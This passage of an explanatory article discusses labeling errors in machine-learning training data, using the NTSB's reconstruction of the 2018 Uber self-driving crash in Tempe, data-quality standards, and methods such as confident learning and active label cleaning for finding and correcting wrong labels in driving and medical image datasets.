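No official crash investigation appears to have blamed a labeling error. The best-documented case that might seem to involve one is the death of a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. An Uber test car hit her as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates major transport accidents, reconstructed what the software did:

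| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Standing still or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
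| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; the software suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Software sounds a warning and plans a gradual slowdown |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, although its sensors had detected her when it was more than 100 meters away. At 44 mph, it needed about 28 meters to stop under the hardest braking the software allowed, not counting the time the brakes took to build up. Whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded its record of her movement and had to start predicting her path again. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. They had also added a one-second delay to avoid braking for false alarms, and had ruled out emergency braking when braking could no longer prevent a collision.

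The NTSB criticized Uber's management of these risks and its supervision of the operator, who had been watching a television show on a phone. It also criticized the company for switching off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, this system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

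None of the NTSB's findings concerns training labels. A person pushing a bicycle is difficult for annotators to label, so contradictory labels could have contributed to the changing classifications, but there is no evidence that they did. The changes were far more dangerous than they needed to be because the tracker discarded an object's history whenever its class changed. Uber later modified the tracker to keep that history.

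Other official records contain no mention of labels either. NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, which summarizes the agency's investigations and was updated in April 2026, lists problems such as limited hazard detection and inattentive drivers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, opened an investigation into the self-driving company Avride in May 2026 after 16 crashes. Avride then recalled 223 vehicles because their software could change lanes without yielding, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*.

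The lack of reported labeling errors is weak evidence that such errors are harmless. A recall notice describes what a car did wrong, but the cause may lie in the training data. For *Crash scenarios involving supervised automation* (Espeland, 2026), NHTSA analysts reviewed 1,493 crashes and sorted them by crash type and vehicle movement, categories that would not reveal a labeling error.

### Safeguards and their common weakness

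Most self-driving cars carry several kinds of sensor, so one may detect what another misses. Liao, Cheng and colleagues report tests at a German intersection in which a detector's average precision (AP) was 28.6 with the car's camera, 57.0 with its lidar and 61.9 with both. But developers often train camera and lidar detectors on the same labeled boxes. Suppose that each detector misses 1% of pedestrians. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000. If half of each detector's misses come from the same gaps in the labels, both miss the same pedestrian about once in 200. Radar offers a more independent check because it measures distance and speed directly, though software still has to decide what the object is.

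Tracking can bridge a few missed frames if the software keeps an object's history. It can't help with an object that the detector never finds, and annotators who overlook an object often miss it for as long as it is visible.

Companies also have far more data than public datasets contain. Abbaspour and colleagues report that Tesla had collected more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving by early 2026, although mileage does not measure label quality. They describe a "data flywheel" in which developers look for wrong predictions and labels in data from cars in use, have those examples relabeled, and retrain the model. This should correct many errors that cause visible problems. It is less likely to catch a pedestrian whom both the model and the annotators overlooked, unless a driver brakes or another sensor gives a conflicting reading.

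Labeling software that runs after a drive can use later frames as well as the current one, but detecting more objects usually means more false detections too. In *Learning to Detect Objects from Multi-Agent LiDAR Scans without Manual Labels* (2025), lowering a detector's confidence threshold from 0.10 to 0.01 raised the share of objects it labeled from 14% to 48%, but reduced the share of its labels that were correct from 92% to 10%. That detector was trained without any manual labels, so a company's software should do much better, though the same trade-off applies.

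Simulated scenes come with perfect labels, and developers can create as many dangerous situations as they like. They can also test a planner against realistic detection errors, as in *EMPERROR* (2024), which uses a model that imitates a detector's mistakes to test whether they make the planner crash. However, such a model learns those mistakes from real drives by comparing the detector's boxes with the labels. If the detector has learned to miss the same people as the annotators, the comparison doesn't reveal those misses, and the simulation leaves them out.

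### Data standards and an acceptable error rate

Two international documents cover this kind of risk. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when a system can't handle a situation even though nothing has broken, such as when a detector fails to recognize a person in an unusual posture. ISO/PAS 8800 deals with AI in road vehicles. Both treat poor training data as a possible cause of danger. But Abbaspour and colleagues describe the existing standards as high-level guidance, so developers still have to decide how many wrong labels are too many.

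Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm propose a way to apply ISO/PAS 8800. Developers would analyze how flaws in a dataset could cause harm, and set measurable requirements for collecting, annotating and maintaining the data. They would keep a record that links each safety goal to a requirement and to the evidence that the data meet it. This record would also help with the altered requirements that Saeeda and colleagues heard about in their interviews.

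To justify a remaining label error rate, a developer might start with the pedestrians the car must detect in time to stop. At 50 km/h, with a half-second delay and braking at 7 m/s², the car needs about 21 meters to stop. The developer could then set a strict limit on missing labels within, for example, 30 meters and a looser one beyond that. A single limit for the whole dataset would be easier to meet but less useful, because thousands of correctly labeled distant cars could keep the overall error rate low even if labels were often missing for children standing between parked cars.

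Next, the developer has to show that the labels meet the limit. If auditors check 3,000 randomly chosen nearby pedestrians and all of them have a box, they can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of all nearby pedestrians lack one. If one box is missing, they need a sample of about 4,700 to reach the same conclusion. They must also search the images afresh instead of only checking existing boxes.

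The developer would then have to show that the remaining errors do little harm. One way is to add more errors of the same kind to the training labels, retrain the system, and measure how many more nearby pedestrians it misses and how often it crashes in simulation. If doubling the errors made no noticeable difference, that would support the claim that the original error rate is tolerable, provided the test labels don't contain the same errors.

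Errors that the auditors share with the annotators are the hardest to find. *Drones as Annotators* (2026) avoids this problem by using a reference vehicle of known size, whose exact position the researchers recorded separately. Even the manually drawn boxes did not match this reference perfectly. A developer could similarly place mannequins at known points along a street, some half hidden behind parked cars, and count how many the annotators label.

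## Finding and correcting wrong labels

Suppose a developer suspects that 5% of the labels on 100,000 X-rays are wrong. At the pay and reading time assumed earlier, having one radiologist reread every film would cost $250,000, or $50 for each of the 5,000 errors. Software can lower that cost by choosing which films to reread first. Developers usually train a model on the labels and look for items where it confidently predicts a different label. This works if the wrong labels are exceptions to a pattern the model learned from the correct ones.

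### Confident learning

A model is a poor judge of the labels it trained on, because it may have memorized the wrong ones. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, therefore check each label with a model that never saw it. Their method has five steps:

1. Divide the data into four parts, train a model on three of them, and predict the labels of the fourth. Repeat until every part has had its turn.
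2. Set a threshold for each class. The threshold for "pneumothorax" is the average probability of pneumothorax among films with that label.
3. Count a film toward a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. If it reaches several thresholds, choose the most probable class. A film that counts toward a class other than its label is a suspect.
4. Scale up the counts to cover the films that reached no threshold. This gives an estimate of how many labels of each kind are wrong.
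5. Remove the suspects and train a new model on the rest, with extra weight for classes that lost many films.

Suppose that films labeled "pneumothorax" get an average probability of 40% for pneumothorax, while films labeled "no pneumothorax" get an average probability of 95% for no pneumothorax. A film labeled "no pneumothorax" is then a suspect if its probability of pneumothorax is 45%, because that exceeds the 40% threshold, even though its current label has a probability of 55%. Models tend to give rare classes low probabilities, so without a separate threshold for each class, the software would fail to flag many mislabeled cases of a rare disease.

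For the fourth step, suppose 900 films are labeled "no pneumothorax", and 600 of them count toward that class and 30 toward pneumothorax. The estimated number of missed cases is 30 / 630 × 900, or about 43.

Northcutt and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 after switching 20% of the labels, mixing up some pairs of classes more often than others. It flagged 86% of the wrong labels, and 67% of the labels it flagged were wrong. In a set of 1,000 images with 200 errors, it would remove 172 mislabeled images and 85 correctly labeled ones. A network trained on the remaining images was still more accurate than one trained on the full set, at 91.1% compared with 78.4%. The best of seven other methods for noisy labels reached 87.8%.

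Real errors were harder for confident learning to find. When people checked 500 of the ImageNet labels it flagged, 58% had some problem, but that figure includes images with several objects and overlapping classes. The method also assumes class-dependent noise. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports a mismatch between the errors people recognize in CIFAR-10 and those confident learning flags.

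Li and colleagues look for wrong labels by tracking the model's predictions throughout training instead of relying on a single prediction. At every pass through the data, their method measures the model's uncertainty about an image. It gives that value a positive sign if the model's top class matches the label and a negative sign if it doesn't, then adds up the signed values. A difficult image with a correct label often starts negative and turns positive later, while a mislabeled image tends to stay negative.

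On CheXpert's report-mined labels, this method had an F1 score of 83.6 out of 100, compared with 68.9 for confident learning. The researchers excluded missing and uncertain labels, so the test probably left out findings the doctor hadn't mentioned, such as many of the enlarged hearts. Both methods scored much lower when errors were less common. On photographs of skin lesions with 10% of the labels switched to plausible wrong classes, this method scored 47.8 and confident learning 38.1.

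### Methods for bounding boxes

An object without a box has no label to check, so the software starts from a detector's predictions. Three methods use them in different ways:

- Loss inspection, by Schubert and colleagues, looks at the penalty that each object produces during training. The unlabeled man behind the van, whom the detector rated 90% likely to be a pedestrian, produced a penalty of 2.3, which would put him near the top of the list.
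- ObjectLab compares the detector's boxes with the labeled ones and gives separate scores for overlooked objects, badly placed boxes and swapped classes. It originally considered only detections with a confidence above 95%.
- MetaDetect trains a second model to estimate whether each detection is right. It flags detections that match no labeled box but that the second model rates as probably correct.

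### Checking KITTI's pedestrians

*From Label Error Detection to Correction* combines these methods with crowd annotators. In its procedure, called Rechecked, a detector proposes boxes, one of the methods ranks them, and the annotators answer short questions about each box, such as whether it contains a real person.

To find out what this procedure misses, the researchers had annotators search 1,497 KITTI images for every pedestrian, both by drawing boxes directly and by marking points first. Eleven annotators then answered each question about a box, and eleven more answered if the first group disagreed. In a sample of 200 images, experts found that the new labels missed about 0.5% of pedestrians.

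The original labels had 896 pedestrians. The researchers counted a person as an error if no original box overlapped that person's new box by at least half, and divided the errors by the sum of errors and original boxes. The loosest count gave 862 errors, or 49%. A stricter count gave 206, or 18%, by including only people who were at least 25 pixels tall, outside KITTI's "don't care" regions and at least 80% likely to be pedestrians. The paper calls 18% a minimum, but its figures for people at least 40 pixels tall give 129 errors, or 13%.

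The table shows how much annotators' time each strategy took:

| Strategy | Seconds per box |
|---|---|
| Draw boxes directly | 44 |
| Mark points, then draw boxes | 93 |
| Combine both searches | 104 |
| Check with one question, 11 answers | 38 |
| Check with two questions, 22 answers | 57 |
| Check with two questions, plus extra answers after disagreement | 78 |
| Check as thoroughly as for the new reference labels | 125 |

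At €4.50 an hour, drawing a box directly and checking it with one question costs about 10 cents. If a detector supplies the box, only the check is needed, which costs about 5 cents. Most of the automated methods found 150 to 200 errors at or below the cost of the cheapest manual strategy.

However, reviewers can't confirm an error that the detector never proposes. Under strict conditions, the detector YOLOX proposed 186 of 330 errors and missed 44%, while Cascade R-CNN proposed 260 and missed 21%. With small and ambiguous people included, up to 66% of the errors were missed. Both detectors were trained on KITTI's own labels, which include few small pedestrians, and they rarely proposed any.

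The cheapest check, which asked eleven people only whether the object was a pedestrian, introduced several hundred new errors, more than it removed. One reason is that eleven answers give an imprecise estimate of the share of all annotators who would call the object a pedestrian. Suppose that share is 75%, and a box needs 80% to count. The object passes by chance 46% of the time with eleven answers, and about 20% of the time with 48. The measured difference between strategies is probably too large, because the reference labels came from the same two questions as the more expensive checks. Still, a team that can't afford a careful review may do better to leave the labels unchanged.

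### A benchmark of real errors

The relabeling of four datasets by Penquitt and colleagues produced a much larger collection of real errors, which they used to test the same three methods. They also tried two simple alternatives. One was to review every detection that matched no label, and the other was to rank those detections by the detector's confidence. The table gives F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100:

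| Method | KITTI | Cityscapes | COCO | Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's confidence | 59.3 | 34.2 | 43.5 | 44.1 |
| ObjectLab | 36.9 | 29.7 | 30.8 | 25.7 |
| MetaDetect | 24.3 | 28.1 | 31.1 | 36.1 |
| Loss inspection | 22.9 | 26.0 | 19.2 | 9.6 |
| Review everything | 3.5 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 0.8 |

Ranking by confidence performed best on every dataset. On KITTI, 57% of the errors it flagged were real, and it found 62% of all errors. On Cityscapes, these figures were only 28% and 44%. Results would probably be somewhat worse in practice, because the researchers used the true errors to choose each method's cut-off.

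The comparison is least fair to loss inspection, which needed a different detector. The other methods all used Grounding DINO, which finds some of the distant cars that KITTI's labels leave out. MetaDetect may have lost that advantage, because its second model learns which detections are right by comparing them with the original labels. It could therefore learn that detections of distant cars are usually wrong.

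Reviewing every suggestion found nearly all the errors, even on KITTI, where the earlier study's detectors had missed many pedestrians. The benchmark kept Grounding DINO's least confident boxes, so its suggestions included the missing objects, but also about 55 false suggestions for each real error. At two seconds per suggestion, a reviewer would need almost two minutes to find each error. Searching each image from scratch would be faster, since it takes about 73 seconds and an average KITTI image has three missing objects.

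These results are much worse than those that researchers usually report for simulated noise. Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them*, tested one method both ways. They altered about a fifth of the labels in their training data by deleting objects, changing classes and inventing objects, and trained a network to find the changes. They then ran it on altered and original Cityscapes labels:

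| | Simulated errors | Real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the test | 3,106 | 459 |
| Errors found | 2,975 (96%) | 323 (70%) |
| False suggestions | 4,423 | 4,568 |
| Share of suggestions that were right | 40% | 7% |

The number of false suggestions barely changed, and the share of suggestions that were correct fell mainly because the original labels contained far fewer known errors. Even if the network had found 96% of the real errors, only 9% of its suggestions would have been right. Some of the "false" suggestions may be real errors, because the list of 459 came from reviewing the suggestions of this method and one other. For the same reason, 70% is probably too high. Simulated noise can therefore help compare two versions of a method, but it is a poor guide to how much reviewing a real dataset will need.

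### Saving experts' time

For medical images, the order of review matters more because each reading is expensive and ambiguous images may need several. Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues, in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, rank images by

priority = −ln(probability of the current label) − entropy of the prediction

The first term is large when the model contradicts the label. Entropy is large when the model is unsure, so subtracting it moves ambiguous images down the list. For three films labeled "no pneumothorax", the formula gives:

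| Model's probability of pneumothorax | First term | Entropy | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.00 | 0.20 | 2.80 |
| 60% | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.15 |

Readers then label the first film until one answer has a majority, and go on to the next.

The researchers simulated this on 26,684 chest X-rays, of which 12.6% had a wrong label for signs of pneumonia. Using a standard model to choose which X-rays to re-read raised the share of correct labels to 90% with a third as many readings as random selection. The best models were up to four times as efficient as random selection. If a correct label needs one confirming reading and a wrong one needs two, random selection would take about 6,200 readings and cost $15,500 at $2.50 each. Selection with the standard model would cost about $5,200.

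In the simulation, a program rather than doctors supplied the new labels, drawing them from probabilities based on the radiologists' earlier readings. More than a third of the errors were random flips that the researchers had added, which are easier to find than human mistakes. They left out the entropy term for X-rays because it made little difference on them.

Bernhardt and colleagues recommend cleaning the test labels first. In an experiment with photographs, the better of two models was 69.9% accurate and the other 65.8%. With 40% of the test labels wrong, the better model scored lower, at 45.9% against 46.5%. After the 20% of images with the highest priority were relabeled, it led again, by 55.9% to 55.3%. To keep the test independent, they advise training the error-finding model on the test set alone and leaving that model out of the comparison.

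*Improving medical annotation quality to decrease labeling burden using stratified noisy cross-validation*, by Hsu, Phene and colleagues, describes a method that gives every label a quality score. The method trains two models on separate halves of the data and keeps rare classes represented. The researchers applied it to retinal photographs labeled for glaucoma risk. A glaucoma specialist relabeled 1,277 photographs with low scores and agreed with the model over the original label more than 85% of the time. At one minute per photograph, relabeling would take about 21 hours and cost $3,200. The researchers also found that the method could halve the labeling work without making the trained model worse. These results don't show how many wrong labels had high scores.

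### Adjudication and second readings

Adjudication sends a senior expert the images that human graders disagree on, rather than images chosen using a model's predictions. *Task-Agnostic Noisy Label Detection via Standardized Loss Aggregation* (Park and Park, 2026) describes this process for JustRAIGS, a collection of 101,423 photographs of the retina. Two graders read each photograph for glaucoma, and a specialist decided when they disagreed. If each reading took one minute, the graders would need about 3,400 hours in total. If they disagreed on 10% of the photographs, the specialist would need about 170 hours.

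The specialist never sees a photograph on which both graders make the same mistake. If each grader independently misses 20% of the glaucoma cases, both miss 4% of them, and more if they find the same cases difficult. The Google panels reduced this risk, but three radiologists had to read every film.

Park and Park propose software that selects photographs for another review after adjudication. It repeatedly divides the collection into five groups, predicts each group's labels with a model trained on the other four, and scores each photograph by how badly the predictions fit its group. After 1,000 repetitions, the area under the ROC curve was 0.94 when 0.1% of the labels were wrong, but only 0.57 when 10% were wrong (0.5 is chance). With so many wrong labels in every group, one more hardly changes the group's score. More repetitions help, but the method is least accurate when the most labels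 are wrong. The researchers tested it only on labels flipped at random.

Teams can also plan second readings while labeling is under way. Al Forhad and Shi (2026), in *Deep Active Re-Labeling*, reserve 20% of the labeling budget for this. They use active learning, in which a model chooses the most informative images to label next. With noisy labels, active learning could do worse than choosing images at random, because it selects images near the boundary between classes, where a wrong label has more influence. Spending that 20% on relabeling improved the results, especially when software selected the suspect labels.

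Al Forhad and Shi argue that the same expert can do the second reading, because an expert is unlikely to make the same error twice. Their calculation treats errors as rare and independent, which is reasonable for lapses of attention. But a radiologist who misses a thin pneumothorax behind a rib will probably miss it again, so a second person is a better choice for difficult images.

In video, one wrong label can spread to many frames. *Robust multi-label surgical tool classification in noisy endoscopic videos* started with one set of labels per video and applied it to individual frames, which multiplied the errors. It then used a group of models to pick out the 24,997 frames whose labels least matched the models' predictions.

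### Training with imperfect labels

A developer can also leave the labels as they are and change how the model learns from them. With soft labels, the model learns the annotators' disagreement instead of a forced answer. If seven of eleven people call a dark smear a pedestrian, the training penalty is

−0.64 × ln(p) − 0.36 × ln(1 − p)

where p is the model's probability that the smear is a pedestrian. This is smallest at p = 0.64. With the majority's answer as the only label, the penalty would keep falling as p approached 1.

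Soft labels suit objects that nobody can identify for certain, even after another reading. But they require several answers per object, and an object that nobody marked has no soft label. In early experiments, Penquitt and colleagues found that training detectors on soft labels only slightly improved how well the detectors' probabilities matched people's answers. They attribute the small gain to loss functions designed for single labels.

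A noise-corrected loss instead adjusts the training penalty to account for known labeling error rates. If annotators miss 30% of pneumothoraces and raise no false alarms, the training program multiplies the model's probability by 0.7 before comparing it with the label. When 42% of similar films have a positive label, the best fit is 0.42 / 0.7, or 60%, the true probability. But if the developer wrongly assumes a 10% miss rate, the model learns 0.42 / 0.9, or 47%. Developers therefore need a carefully relabeled sample to estimate the error rates, and the correction still fails when those rates vary from image to image.

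Bernhardt and colleagues compared relabeling with other remedies on a small set of photographs in which 30% of the training labels were wrong. Early-learning regularization is Liu and colleagues' method for preventing memorization. Pretraining means the network first learned from images without labels.

| Training | Noisy labels | After relabeling a third of the images | All labels clean |
|---|---|---|---|
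| Standard | 64.1% | 70.9% | 73.6% |
| Early-learning regularization | 67.0% | – | – |
| With pretraining | 78.7% | 80.3% | 80.7% |

Relabeling helped more than early-learning regularization, but pretraining helped far more than either. A developer with many unlabeled images should probably try pretraining before paying for new training labels, though the two can also work together. Noise-robust training can also be combined with removing suspect labels. Four noise-robust training methods all did better on skin lesions after Li and colleagues removed the labels their method flagged. The test set still needs relabeling, whichever of these methods is used in training.

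### Errors that the model has learned

All the methods that rely on a model tend to miss mistakes that annotators make consistently, because a model trained on their labels learns the mistakes too.

Suppose again that annotators miss 60% of distant pedestrians, so that a well-fitted detector gives even an obvious one a probability of 40%. The loss is then −ln(0.6), or about 0.5, for a pedestrian without a box and −ln(0.4), or about 0.9, for a pedestrian with one. Loss inspection would therefore rank the correct boxes as more suspicious than the missing ones. Predicting each part of the data with a model trained on the others doesn't help, because boxes are missing at the same rate in every part.

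Bernhardt and colleagues acknowledge that consistent errors may go undetected, and suggest combining models of different designs. This helps if the models make different mistakes, but not if they all learned the same one from the labels. A general-purpose detector not fine-tuned on those labels is more independent of them. This may be why Grounding DINO did so well on KITTI, although its own training labels could have similar gaps.

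The developer should use part of the review budget to check randomly chosen items that the software did not flag. Reviewers should read these without seeing the existing labels or the model's predictions. If they find six missed pneumothoraces in 300 unflagged X-rays, there are probably around 2,000 in a collection of 100,000 unflagged X-rays.
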